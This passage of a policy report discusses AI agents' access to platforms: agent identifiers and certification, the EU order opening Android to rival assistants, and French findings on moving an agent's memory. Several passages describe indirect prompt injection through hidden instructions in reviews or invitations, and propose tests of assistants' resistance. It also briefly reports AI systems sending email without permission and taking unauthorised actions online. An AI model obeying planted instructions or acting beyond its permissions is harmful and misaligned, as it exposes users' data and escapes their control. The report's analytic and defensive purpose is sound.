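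A small calculation shows when honesty pays. Suppose access to a shop is worth V to an agent's provider. If the agent identifies itself, the shop refuses it with probability q. If it hides, the shop catches it with probability d, blocks it and obtains a penalty f from the provider. Being honest is worth (1 − q)V and hiding is worth (1 − d)V − df, so honesty pays better when

q < d(1 + f/V)

Let V = 100 and d = 0.3. With no penalty, providers do better to identify their agents if the shop refuses fewer than 30% of identified agents. If the shop refuses all of them, the penalty for hiding must exceed 233, more than twice the value of access, before identifying is the better choice. These numbers are invented, and real providers also care about their reputations. But a shop that admits more identified agents needs less detection and smaller penalties to persuade other providers to identify theirs.

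Disguising agents also does harm beyond the shop. Suppose someone plants an instruction in a product review that makes one company's agents order the wrong item. If the agents are disguised, the shop's records will show several hundred customers making an odd purchase. The shop can't report the fault to the agent's provider, and it can't suspend the agent without suspending the customers.

### Identifiers, identity binding and certificates

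A user-agent string is a weak form of identification because any program can send any string. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) describes stronger ones. Its agent identifier is a unique label for one instance of an agent, meaning the model and its software as they run for a particular user, with their own history and tools. The joinery's purchasing agent would have a different identifier from the same product running at the furniture shop next door, so a merchant could block one without blocking the other. The identifier could also connect an agent to any helpers it creates, and link incidents involving the same agent on different platforms. It would need cryptographic protection to prevent one agent from impersonating another.

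Some existing tools can partly identify an agent. A login token identifies an agent only at the service that issued it. An IP address may change, and several people may share it.

Identity binding ties an agent to a person or company that can answer for what it does. Someone verifies that party's identity, then links it to the agent or its actions, much as a registry connects a car's number plate to its owner. The merchant doesn't have to learn the name, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it when there is a legal claim. Someone would still have to collect personal data, which thieves might steal, and identity binding could discourage whistleblowers who depend on anonymity. Chan and colleagues accept that it won't suit every use of agents.

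Certification adds verified claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use, whether a person reviews its actions, or how it treats sensitive information. The certifier must also be able to withdraw a certificate. An independent finding on how Muse stores passwords would give Amazon better evidence than Meta's assurance. If the finding was good, Amazon would have a weaker reason to refuse access.

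Certificates can mislead, however. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies and often did no checking. A 2009 study they cite found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, perhaps because the worst sites had the most to gain from a seal. American telephone carriers similarly gave the top attestation to paying customers too readily. There are also claims that no one can currently verify, such as a promise that an agent will never break a safety rule.

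These measures would make incidents easier to investigate, even at companies that never see the agent's internal records. Chan and colleagues point out that a model's developer may not observe what an agent does to others, and that no intermediary can monitor an agent running entirely on a user's own computer. The shops and other agents it deals with might be the only outside sources of information about what it did. An identifier would at least let them report which agent was involved.

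### A duty to identify and a duty to admit

Legislators could require agents to identify themselves and, in return, forbid large platforms to refuse an agent merely because it is an agent or belongs to a competitor. The Ninth Circuit's ruling removes one legal means of stopping unidentified agents, but it doesn't require agents to identify themselves, and Amazon may still exclude by contract those that do.

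US telephone law requires carriers both to connect and to sign calls. It leaves removals to the regulator, so a carrier can't cut off a competitor just by declaring its calls unsafe. For agents, the hard part would be deciding which grounds for refusal to allow. The answers below are one possible set.

| Reason for refusing an agent | Should the platform be able to refuse? |
|---|---|
| Its identifier is missing, false or stolen | Yes |
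| It fails a published security test that the platform's own agent also has to pass | Yes, until it passes |
| It is taking part in an attack | Yes, at once, with a prompt outside review |
| It makes too many requests | No, but the platform may limit or charge for them |
| It ignores advertisements | No, though the platform may charge a reasonable fee |
| It competes with the platform's own agent | No |

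The fee for ignoring advertisements would probably cause the most argument. Amazon could reasonably ask to be paid for running a store whose adverts nobody sees, but it could also set the fee so high that only its own agents would be worth using. Meta's charge for WhatsApp messages raises the same problem. Someone independent would have to examine the platform's costs to judge whether a fee was fair, which would be slow and contentious.

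Admitting agents would not be enough, because a shop that can recognise them can also treat them worse. It might show them higher prices or leave out the cheapest offers. Chan and colleagues warn that criminals could also use identifiers to find and attack valuable agents. The duty not to discriminate would therefore have to cover prices and search results, and the law would have to limit who could see and record an identifier.

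A small timber merchant probably shouldn't have to accept every outside agent. The case for requiring access is strongest for platforms that customers can't easily avoid, and the European Union's Digital Markets Act already imposes some interoperability duties on the largest platforms.

Platforms could also attract agents without a legal duty. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents, with faster responses or higher limits than pages designed for people. An online shop could close its agent channel during an attack while human customers kept buying. They consider creating these channels urgent, because agents would have less reason to use them once they could handle ordinary websites well.

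### Whether platforms can keep agents out

That ability is central to *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026). A walled garden is a service whose owner decides which outside products can connect to it. Marro and Torr argue that agents will make walled gardens hard to maintain. Models can translate between data formats and write connecting software, so linking two services costs much less. And where a platform offers no interface for programs, an agent can read the screen and click the buttons as a person would. Marro and Torr call the result universal interoperability, meaning that any two digital services could exchange data through an AI adapter, whether or not their owners had planned for it.

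Their evidence for the second reason includes results from WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks. The best agents' success rate rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. By then, every major AI laboratory had released an agent that can operate a browser.

The claim about cheaper connections seems right, and Codex's importer for Claude Code sessions is a small example. The WebArena benchmark is weaker evidence about barriers to agents, because its sites are copies made for research and don't try to keep agents out, whereas Amazon does. Amazon recognised Muse and showed a warning to Muse's users, although it says the agent doesn't identify itself. Amazon claimed that it could not tell Comet from a human shopper, perhaps because Comet runs in the shopper's own browser. An agent that can perform every step a person can may still be recognisable by its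 speed, network address or pattern of visits.

A platform can also enforce its rules against the customer. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, Amazon can still tell shoppers that they break its terms by sending an agent. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether users might also face legal claims. Few people would risk losing an account with years of orders for the convenience of an automated purchase.

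On WhatsApp, the assistants also needed accounts that millions of people could message. Meta decides who may have one, so an assistant could not get one through skill at using a screen. Anthropic was refusing to sell computing time at a subscription price. Other runtimes imitated Claude Code, but Anthropic noticed and blocked them. Marro and Torr's argument works best for services that a customer already has the right to use, such as her own shopping account, and less well when an outsider wants something from the platform for itself.

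Marro and Torr concede several risks. People who only supervise an automated system become worse at stepping in when it fails. A malicious page can trick an agent into revealing passwords. An agent may match the wrong fields when it moves data and corrupt the records without anyone noticing, and a page redesign can break a working connection. Platforms may retaliate with decoy pages, harder tests for visitors or deliberately false data. Marro and Torr regard these risks as problems for engineers and regulators to solve, and think the gains in competition are worth them.

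To control the risks, they propose that each agent carry a signed document listing which services it may use, what it may do there and how often. A separate program would check every action against the document, and another could stop the agent or reverse what it had done. The user's side could run much of this alone, but a website can enforce the limits only if it accepts the document and recognises the agent carrying it. The safer version of universal interoperability therefore needs cooperation from the platforms that agents are supposed to be able to bypass. Some platforms may cooperate, since an online shop that can't reliably keep agents out might prefer them to use a channel where it can count them.

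Marro and Torr also accept that lock-in could move from the platforms to the agents. The joinery's owner might use one agent to buy from thirty merchants through their ordinary websites. She could easily drop any of the merchants, but the agent's provider would be harder to leave because it would hold her passwords for all thirty, her order histories and everything the agent had learned about the websites. Marro and Torr recommend open-source agents to guard against hidden favouritism by the provider, along with logs that record which services an agent considered and why it chose one.

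## The European order to open Android to rival assistants

In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android that Google's own assistant, Gemini, has. The order sets the terms of access in advance, whereas regulators and courts responded to Amazon and Meta after those companies had decided which outside agents to admit. Google may require a security certificate for the functions that let an assistant search a user's apps or operate them, but not for live access to the microphone, camera and screen. The order is close to the rule suggested above for shops, that a platform may refuse an agent that fails a published test its own agent also has to pass.

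### The duty and its exception

The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law, places duties on gatekeepers, the large platforms through which other businesses reach their customers. The Commission designated Android and seven other Google services under the Act in September 2023, and Google has had to comply since March 2024. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies' services and devices effective interoperability, free of charge, with the operating-system features that its own products use. For example, if Gemini can read a calendar through Android, a rival assistant must be able to do so too.

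The article's one exception lets a gatekeeper take measures to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of its system, provided they are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and the gatekeeper justifies them. The exception doesn't cover privacy, but the Act separately requires gatekeepers to follow privacy and cybersecurity law while carrying out their duties. The makers of rival assistants must also obey the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

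Phrases such as "effective interoperability" are open to dispute, so the Commission can open a specification proceeding to spell out what one company has to do. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the outcome is binding, but the proceeding doesn't decide whether the company has broken the law and can't lead to a fine. The Commission opened the Android proceeding in January 2026, published draft measures in April and adopted the final decision on July 16.

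### Why the Commission acted

About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone. They can install ChatGPT or Claude, but the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes many of Android's deeper functions as almost exclusively available to Gemini. For example, Google allowed only the phone's default assistant to search data across apps, and a phone can have only one default assistant.

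In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, Fiona Scott Morton (2026) makes the economic case for acting early. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it has no other way to reach them. Google used to pay phone makers, browsers and Apple tens of billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default, which deprived rivals of the queries they needed to improve. American and European authorities tried for more than a decade to undo the result and largely failed. Scott Morton concedes that AI assistants compete vigorously today and that it isn't clear whether Google will try to exclude rivals. But she argues that if the market tipped towards Gemini, it could do so faster than any court could respond.

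The same argument applies to leaving an unsafe assistant. Someone who distrusts Gemini has little reason to replace it with an assistant that can't open her calendar. Losing functions discourages switching, and exporting Gemini's memory wouldn't restore them. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026) adds that a rival might collect less data or process more of it on the phone, but needs the same calendar and tools to compete. The functions that Google must open don't transfer what Gemini has learned about its user, though a new assistant could recover some of that by reading the same emails and appointments.

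### The eleven features

The Commission's list follows the steps of a request. The user activates the assistant, it finds out what she needs, it acts, and it uses the phone's computing power along the way.

| Group | Feature | What it lets an assistant do | May Google require a certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press of the home button | Open over whatever is on the screen | No |
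| Invocation | Always-on hotword detection | Respond to its own spoken phrase, even when the display is off | No |
| Context | Centralised access to app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Combine screen contents, location and other signals to make unprompted suggestions | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live microphone, camera, screen and speaker streams | No |
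| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Perform tasks that apps offer, including Gmail, Calendar and six other Google apps | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate an app by imitating a person's taps and typing | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as Bluetooth or brightness | Yes |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use the AI models already on the phone, with the same performance as Google's services | No |
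| Resources | On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Other accounts give different totals, but they don't seem to disagree about what Google has to open. The April draft had thirteen headings. The final list has eleven because the Commission now treats proactive suggestions as part of context-aware intelligence, and access to Google's apps as part of structured on-device integration. Alba Ribera Martínez's *Keeping the Gate* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026) counts twelve in the final list. She thinks proactive suggestions were dropped, but that integration with Google's services continues under the name "features for access to resources". The Commission uses that name for the whole fourth group, so eleven seems to be the better count. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for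 None* counted nine in the draft, perhaps by combining related headings.

Google must provide all eleven free of charge, including on Android phones that other companies make. A rival's access must work as well as Gemini's, without needlessly awkward settings, and Google can't limit it to the default assistant. Google must also supply documentation, let developers test their products, and give rivals any new function of these features when its own services get it.

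Google must publish draft certification terms by February 1, 2027, so that other companies and the Commission can comment on them. The final terms are due by May 1, when Google must also start accepting applications. Most of the features must arrive with the next major version, Android 18, by August 1, 2027. Google has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own hotwords at once. A company that applied on May 1 should have an answer by May 29. If it failed, it would have about nine weeks to correct the fault and try again before the features are due.

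### How an assistant would move a meeting

Bologa uses the example of an assistant that rearranges a meeting. Suppose the joinery's owner has installed a rival assistant on her Android phone, and the timber merchant emails asking to move their Thursday meeting to Friday. She is driving, so she says the assistant's wake phrase and asks it to deal with the message.

A low-power chip in the phone recognises the phrase, using a sound model from the assistant's maker. The maker needs no certificate for this. The assistant then has to find the merchant's email and check Friday's appointments. It could do this through centralised access to app data or through the functions that Gmail and Calendar offer to assistants, and Google may require a certificate for either route.

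Friday morning is free, so the assistant sends a reply and changes the calendar entry. Both are structured actions and fall under the same certificate. The merchant also wants visitors to register in its own app, which doesn't offer assistants such functions. The assistant would use screen automation, which also needs a certificate, to open the app in a separate virtual window and fill in the form as the owner would. Background execution needs no certificate and lets the assistant finish while the phone shows her a map.

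An uncertified assistant could therefore hear the request and keep running, but it couldn't use Android's new channels to search the owner's calendar, send the reply or fill in the form. It might still be able to read the email if she had granted it live access to the screen and later opened the message herself. Google may restrict access to screen contents, which the Commission lists under context-aware intelligence, but not to the live screen, which the Commission lists under ambient data. Certification seems to limit an assistant's actions more reliably than its access to information.

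The certificate also covers only these Android features. An assistant could move the meeting without a certificate if it used the owner's login to reach her mail and calendar over the internet, much as the agent in the earlier calendar example worked through an MCP server.

### What an assistant must show, and to whom

Ribera Martínez quotes several conditions that Google may include. An assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret what a user wants and act on it independently. It must also be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". One important risk is indirect prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack that Brave's researchers used on Comet. For example, a stranger might send an invitation with hidden instructions to forward the owner's recent emails. The developer must keep up with newly discovered vulnerabilities and have procedures for checking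 how well its assistant resists attack. Bologa mentions further conditions about following the user's intent and collecting no more data than necessary.

The first condition is strange for a security test. A program that could only reschedule meetings might be safer than a general assistant because it would have fewer ways to go wrong, but it might not reason well enough to qualify. Services that don't use AI can apply through a separate process, but it isn't clear where a small single-purpose AI tool would fit.

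A developer can apply to Google or to an independent trusted certification authority approved by Google. Whichever body receives the application must assess it within four weeks, use objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and add no commercial conditions. Google's own services must meet the same eligibility conditions.

After certification, Google can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could immediately harm users. It can also revoke a certificate. Developers can appeal to a body that Google appoints. The FCC, which regulates American telephone carriers and doesn't compete with them, was slow to remove Belthrough. Google could probably stop a dangerous assistant much sooner, but it would also gain users by stopping a harmless competitor.

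Users can opt out of certification for a particular assistant on their own phones, and the assistant then gets the restricted features without having passed. They could therefore still use an assistant that Google or a certifier had wrongly rejected.

The terms due in February will also have to cover updates. Providers often replace the model inside an assistant, and the new model may be more or less vulnerable to hidden instructions than the old one. Without retesting, the certificate would soon be out of date. But if every new model needed another four-week assessment, rivals would fall behind Gemini unless Google waited as well. A short repeat of the attack tests, for Gemini as well as its rivals, would probably be enough for most updates.

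### Live microphone, camera and screen access

Google asked the Commission to let it restrict the other six features too. Bologa reports that the Commission refused, reasoning that rivals were getting only the access Google's services already had, but left Google free to ask again. Any app can therefore request these features, whatever its purpose.

Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who lead Google's work on Android security and privacy, object most strongly to this part of the decision in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They warn that continuous, hidden access to microphones and screens is what malware developers want. Apple (2026) had warned of accidental or unauthorised recording in its response to the April draft. Apple has its own reasons to resist, since the Commission could make similar demands of the iPhone.

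The word "hidden" is open to dispute. Under the decision, rivals receive live sensor data on the same conditions of user consent and awareness as Google, so an app that secretly recorded people would break the rules. But consent offers limited protection. Bologa points out that a user may understand why an assistant needs to hear a conversation without knowing whether its maker can keep the recording safe. An assistant can also treat consent to one action as consent to another. Bologa cites a researcher's report in *Nature* that ChatGPT sent emails from the researcher's account without explicit permission after being told only to "continue".

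The Commission treats Gemini's position as proof that no outside check is needed. But Google checks Gemini itself, and it would lose a lot of trust if Gemini leaked recordings from millions of phones. An unknown developer has much less to lose. The present division is also hard to justify by risk alone, because Google may demand a certificate from an assistant that switches off Bluetooth but not from one that receives a live feed from the microphone. Google could present evidence of abuse later, but strangers would already have the recordings by then.

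A better rule might separate short uses from continuous ones. An assistant that listens for twenty seconds after its wake phrase poses a much smaller risk than one that streams an entire working day to a remote server. Short uses could remain open to everyone, while continuous use could require a certificate from every company that wants it, including Google.

### The contrast with Apple

Ribera Martínez worries instead that Google received too much power. In March 2025 the Commission specified how Apple must open the iPhone's operating system to other companies' connected devices, such as headphones and smartwatches. It ruled that the choice of who benefits "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". Apple also couldn't exclude companies merely because it didn't trust them, the Commission said, since nobody outside Apple could verify that judgement. The Commission found that legislators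 had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access but had chosen integrity as the only one.

Sixteen months later, the Commission let Google examine its competitors one by one. Several of the conditions concern the developer's procedures and vigilance, which is close to asking whether Google trusts the developer. Ribera Martínez notes that the five restricted features are almost exactly those with the greatest competitive value. An assistant is most useful when it can read a person's messages and act in her name, and an attacker would want the same powers, so the overlap doesn't necessarily mean Google chose these features to hurt its rivals.

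She thinks the change most likely happened because the Commission sees AI agents as a different kind of risk from connected devices. That seems reasonable. Bad headphones could leak the sound that passes through them, but an assistant with screen automation can do almost anything its user can do in an app, and a stranger's email may be enough to misdirect it. This difference justifies a test, but not necessarily one that a competitor controls.

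More practically, she complains that nobody can measure whether an assistant is "adequately hardened". A regulator can check automatically whether an app has a particular permission, but somebody has to judge hardening, and that person may work for Google. The four-week limit prevents Google from leaving an application unanswered, but Google could still refuse it quickly on vague grounds.

The final decision also makes Google harder to monitor. In April the Commission planned for Google to send it publishable versions of five kinds of progress report as they fell due. Google will now automatically send a publishable version of only the final report on each feature, and the Commission must ask for publishable versions of the others. Ribera Martínez compares this to replacing fire alarms, where outsiders notice trouble and alert the regulator, with police patrols, where the regulator has to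 look for trouble itself. She takes these terms from the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz.

She finds a similar shift in the technical requirements. The draft told Google to create or open an interface through which developers could register hotword sound models. The final version requires only that developers be able to register them. This gives Google more freedom over the design, and its engineers may find a safer one. But it may also make compliance harder to check. A developer can test a documented interface by calling it, whereas the Commission may have to run Gemini and a rival assistant side by side to find out whether they have equal access.

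### Google's objections to the safeguards

As part of its case, Google maintains in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely, with phone makers helping to vet them. A phone maker can examine a partner's software closely, but under this arrangement access depended on private agreements, so a small developer with a well-protected assistant had no right to have it tested.

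Kleidermacher and Liderman think the user's option to bypass certification would help scammers. A caller posing as the owner's bank could persuade her to install an "assistant", switch off the certification requirement and approve everything the program asks for. The program could then operate her apps. They cite an estimate that people lost $442 billion to scams in one year, but that figure covers every kind of fraud and doesn't measure how many people would fall for this trick. Still, if even a small share of Android's European users did, there would be many victims.

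Removing the bypass would make Google's certification system the only route to the restricted features. It would be better to keep the bypass but make it slow to use. Android could impose a day's delay and block changes to the setting during phone calls, which would defeat many scams that depend on keeping the victim on the line. The decision forbids unnecessary obstacles, so Google would have to show that the delay was necessary. Bologa wants independent experts to test whether the existing safeguards can withstand such scams, and the results would help determine how long the delay should be.

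Google's third objection is that an app could gain access through an outside certifier "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers", as Kleidermacher and Liderman write. Ribera Martínez describes Google as approving the certifiers and revoking certificates. Both accounts can be right if Google is complaining only that an approved certifier could decide alone whether to certify an app. Google wants the final say over that decision too, and argues that it has the best information about attacks on Android phones. That is probably true, but Google could give the certifiers that information without keeping a veto over its competitors.

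Twelve security specialists signed the blog post in support of Google's call for consultation with experts. Several work for companies that test or certify products, such as DEKRA, Applus+ and TrustCB, and might earn money from a larger certification programme. Their support for consultation doesn't mean they share every objection in the post.

Google's critics also have interests and blind spots. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, dismissed Google's privacy and security arguments as lobbying. Hirst (2026), in *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*, reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of data they share. Nobody can promise that about software that reads emails from strangers, and the Commission probably would not have allowed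 certification for five features if it thought they carried no risk.

By contrast, Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026) complains that Google is not allowed to apply any checks or oversight to rival assistants. This is wrong about the five restricted features and about suspension. The blog's more specific concerns apply better to the unrestricted features. For example, an assistant could send what it hears to the cloud or drain the battery by running in the background as much as its maker likes.

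### Testing Google's assistant too

Bologa's proposal would answer part of the complaint about vague criteria. She wants certifiers to test a meeting assistant with a malicious invitation, an attempt to send data to an unapproved service, and a calendar permission the user has withdrawn. Each test has an observable result, such as whether the assistant obeys the instruction hidden in the invitation or keeps reading the calendar after losing permission. Google's own assistant would face the same tests wherever it has comparable powers. Independent certifiers and the Commission could see the sensitive details.

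Testing Gemini would help define "adequately". Suppose a certifier sent 200 malicious invitations to each assistant, and Gemini obeyed 4 while a rival obeyed 6. That gap could easily be chance, so Google would have no good reason to refuse the rival. If the rival obeyed 30, the refusal would be fair. The comparison also needs an upper limit, because if both assistants obeyed 30, they would be equal but neither should have access to users' email.

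The test would also put pressure on Google, whose objections to rivals would be more convincing if outsiders could see how Gemini performs under the same attacks. A much better result for Gemini would give Google strong evidence for strict terms. If Gemini did no better than its rivals, users would learn that the phone's built-in assistant protected them less than they had supposed.

There is no agreed set of tests yet. Kleidermacher and Liderman note that the European standard for securing AI, published in December 2025, doesn't cover threats specific to agents. They take this as a reason for Google to keep control of certification, but Google would then be devising the standard as it applied it. Bologa suggests that competition officials draw on the work of the Commission's AI Office, which has sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. She also cites the July intrusion at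 Hugging Face by OpenAI models, and a cyber evaluation in which AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately weakened the safeguards and found no resulting harm, so the evaluation is weak evidence about ordinary phone assistants. It does suggest that a certifier should look for actions nobody asked for, even when no attacker is involved.

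### The appeal, and whether rivals will use the access

On September 28, 2026, Google and its parent company Alphabet asked the EU's General Court to annul all or part of the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google is also appealing a separate order to share search data, and that it argues both orders weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks for users. The case is pending, and Google must still publish its draft certification terms by February 1.

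Rival assistants may not adopt the functions Google has to build. Daring Fireball thinks it most likely that Google will spend years on them and no major assistant will use them, because they will exist only on Android and only in the EU. Apple had to allow other companies' browser engines on European iPhones, and no company has released one. That comparison may be too pessimistic, since Google says tens of millions of people already use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day, and adding functions to an existing app is probably less work than maintaining a separate browser for Europe. A small developer might still decide that certification and repeated testing cost too much for one market.

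ICLE's *EU's Android AI Mandate Could Leave Europeans With Less Choice* (2026) argues that Europeans could end up with fewer assistants. Google might, for instance, comply by removing Gemini's deep access in Europe, although Daring Fireball doubts that the decision permits this. Doing so would eliminate screen automation and its dangers, but the joinery's owner would be no better able to replace Gemini with a safer assistant, since neither could fill in the merchant's form for her.

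## The French inquiry into AI agents and the transfer of memory

Under the European order, what Gemini has learned about a phone's owner stays with Google. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, addressed that problem on July 17, 2026, in an opinion on the whole AI agent sector. *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026) concludes that stored histories make agents more personal but also make switching between them costly and difficult.

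The opinion is advisory. The Autorité did not decide whether any company had broken competition law, and no company has to follow its recommendations.

### How the Autorité gathered its evidence

The Autorité opened the inquiry on its own initiative on January 8, 2026. A public consultation from January 29 to March 6 drew about 40 contributions, and officials also interviewed companies and consulted regulators in France and abroad. On June 10, the Autorité held a hearing with Google and OpenAI, businesses such as the retailer Cdiscount and the broadcaster TF1, and the French data protection authority. The opinion quotes the consultation's respondents without naming them, so readers often can't tell whether a complaint about lock-in comes from a customer or a competitor.

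The Autorité also ran an experiment in late May, in which it put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini and logged which websites each one consulted and which it cited. PPC Land reports that ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87.4% of the questions about finding a product but cited it in only 1.0% of the answers. Anyone who monitored ChatGPT only by reading its citations would have missed nearly all of its use of Reddit for these questions. The Autorité cautions that the results are not statistically significant, and the experiment did not test what happens when a user changes agents.

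### Where the 84% figure comes from

According to the opinion, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global AI agent sector in May 2026. The Autorité took this figure from a news article about data from the market-research firm Sensor Tower. *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's figures for the end of May as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and about 10.3% for Claude, a total of about 84.4%.

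Sensor Tower (2026) says this kind of share counts unique users across mobile apps and the web. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a month therefore counts as much as someone who runs a business with it. The figure also covers AI assistants in general, and many of their users only chat, so it is a poor guide to who supplies the agents that place orders or edit files.

The top three are different when measured by time spent in assistant apps. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini together accounted for nearly 90% of that time in the first quarter of 2026. The sector looks concentrated by either measure, but whether Anthropic ranks among the leaders depends on which one is used.

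Neither figure measures lock-in, since three companies could share a market even if customers moved between them every week. ChatGPT's share has fallen steadily since September 2025, and EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* reports that consumers are switching between assistants. As with the enterprise market shares, though, this doesn't prove that switching is easy.

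### What a user loses by switching

The Autorité accepts that many people and companies use several agents at once, which limits lock-in. They can do this cheaply because basic versions are free, and some agents are better suited to particular jobs. But a person who uses Claude for programming and ChatGPT for travel can't necessarily replace one with the other.

An individual who switches agents loses past conversations and any "project" spaces, which store working rules so that the user needn't repeat them. The new agent's answers will suit the user less well until it learns the same things. A company has to retrain its staff, connect the new agent to its tools and accept lower productivity for a while. Some respondents also mentioned security authorisations, data-governance requirements and multi-year contracts.

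The Autorité thinks the problem could become central if agents turn into platforms through which people reach most other services, because users would then tend to settle on one agent. Its discussion of switching describes these losses but doesn't estimate their size, so it is better evidence of how stored histories could tie people to an agent than of how strongly they do so now.

### Moving conversations and summaries

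A file of old conversations is the simplest thing to move, and the main consumer assistants let people download one. The file contains what the user and the assistant wrote, but a new agent may not be able to read eighteen months of it at once. It would have to search for passages that seemed relevant, and it might find three prices for oak without being able to determine which was current.

A written summary is easier to use. In March 2026, Anthropic promoted a tool that gives users a prompt to paste into their old assistant. The old assistant replies with a summary of the information it has about them, which they then paste into Claude. Google has offered a very similar tool for Gemini in France since early May.

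These tools have the advantage of working without any agreement between the two companies, but the Autorité points out that the old provider could stop them by instructing its model to refuse such requests. They also suit a complete switch better than using two agents side by side, because the copied memory is out of date as soon as the user tells one of them something new.

Tech Policy Press' *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age* argues that prompts, memories and projects are very easy to format and share because they are essentially plain text. This is true of everything users can see, but an agent in the middle of a long task also depends on material that isn't visible to them.

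### State that only the old provider can use

Mozilla.ai describes this hidden material in *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*. The company gains if developers worry about lock-in, because it is building Otari, a product meant to give them control over their models and agents, but its technical description is still useful.

Many models write out reasoning before they answer. To carry that reasoning from one step of a task to the next, a developer can let OpenAI store the conversation on its servers, or can store it and send it back each time with the reasoning encrypted. When a conversation grows too long, OpenAI can also compress it into another encrypted item. The joinery could therefore keep the whole file on its own computer and still be unable to read part of it or use that part with another company's model. Mozilla.ai says that Anthropic and Google also encrypt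 their models' reasoning.

This hidden state can greatly affect performance. Mozilla.ai cites OpenAI's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on both persistent reasoning and automatic compression, and the model also wrote about a sixth as much text.

That gain doesn't measure what a customer would lose by leaving. A new provider's model can keep its own reasoning once it starts a task, so switching mainly harms work already in progress. A summary can still pass on the old model's conclusions, but the new model has to reconstruct how they fit together. Mozilla.ai also argues that models do much better in their makers' own runtimes, but Arjmandi's tests don't support this.

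Providers have a reason to hide their models' reasoning even if they don't mean to lock customers in, because competitors could use it to train their own models. But hiding it can hinder investigations. If the joinery's agent ordered timber twice, the reasoning behind the second order might be readable only by the company whose model made the mistake. The owner can't take that evidence with her if she switches providers, so an investigator would need the old provider to keep it and hand over a readable copy.

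### Measuring what survives

The Autorité wants users to be able to switch agents "without significant loss of information or functionality". It doesn't define "significant", and it didn't test the import tools. The nearest evidence is Choi and colleagues' experiment on inherited histories, where the results favoured a summary over the full record. Those histories were much shorter than the one a year and a half of business would produce.

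The joinery could test the import on its forty old purchasing decisions. If the old agent gets 36 right, and the new agent gets 26 right with no memory and 34 with the imported summary, the import has narrowed the gap between the two agents from ten decisions to two. Both runs on the new agent use the same model, so the improvement comes from the memory or from chance. Repeated runs would reduce the effect of chance.

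The owner should also look at the decisions that the import made worse. An agent that has no record of a supplier might ask her about it, whereas one with an outdated note might order from the wrong place without asking. A provider that advertises only how many facts its tool transferred would leave out these errors.

### Which laws cover an agent's memory

European law contains several rights to move data, but none was written with an agent's memory in mind.

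The GDPR gives people the right to receive personal data they have provided to a company, in a machine-readable format, and to pass it to another company. This right applies when the company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. European data protection authorities interpret "provided" to include data recorded as a person uses a service, but not conclusions the company draws from it. The owner's messages would therefore qualify, while a note that she gives in when an agent asks twice probably wouldn't. She could request a copy of that note under her separate right of access, though not necessarily in a form that another agent could use.

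A provider normally has a month to respond to either request, which is a long wait for someone who is leaving because she thinks the model is unsafe. These rights also belong to individuals, so the joinery, as a company, can't use them to recover its timber prices.

The Digital Markets Act goes further for users of gatekeepers' designated services, who can demand continuous, real-time access to their data. But the Autorité notes that the European Commission had not designated any AI service under the Act by July 2026. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) points out that the Act covers AI features inside a designated service but may not cover a standalone assistant, however large it becomes. A person who uses Gemini through Android might therefore have a stronger claim to their data than a person who uses ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT has far more users.

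The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is more promising for the joinery because companies can use it too. It requires cloud providers to help customers switch. Under the Act as adopted, the old provider can require at most two months' notice and normally has 30 days to complete the transfer. The Autorité says the Act doesn't cover AI agents as such, but that its portability rules could apply if an agent depends on a cloud service. Even then, the Act exempts the provider's trade secrets, and a provider would probably argue that hidden reasoning is a trade secret.

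| Law | Who can use it | What it could move | Main gap for agent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Individuals | Personal data they supplied, including by using the service | The agent's conclusions; a company's business records |
| Digital Markets Act | Users of designated services | Data they supplied or generated, in real time | No designated AI service |
| Data Act | Customers of cloud services, including companies | Inputs, outputs and related records | Uncertain application to agents; trade secrets |

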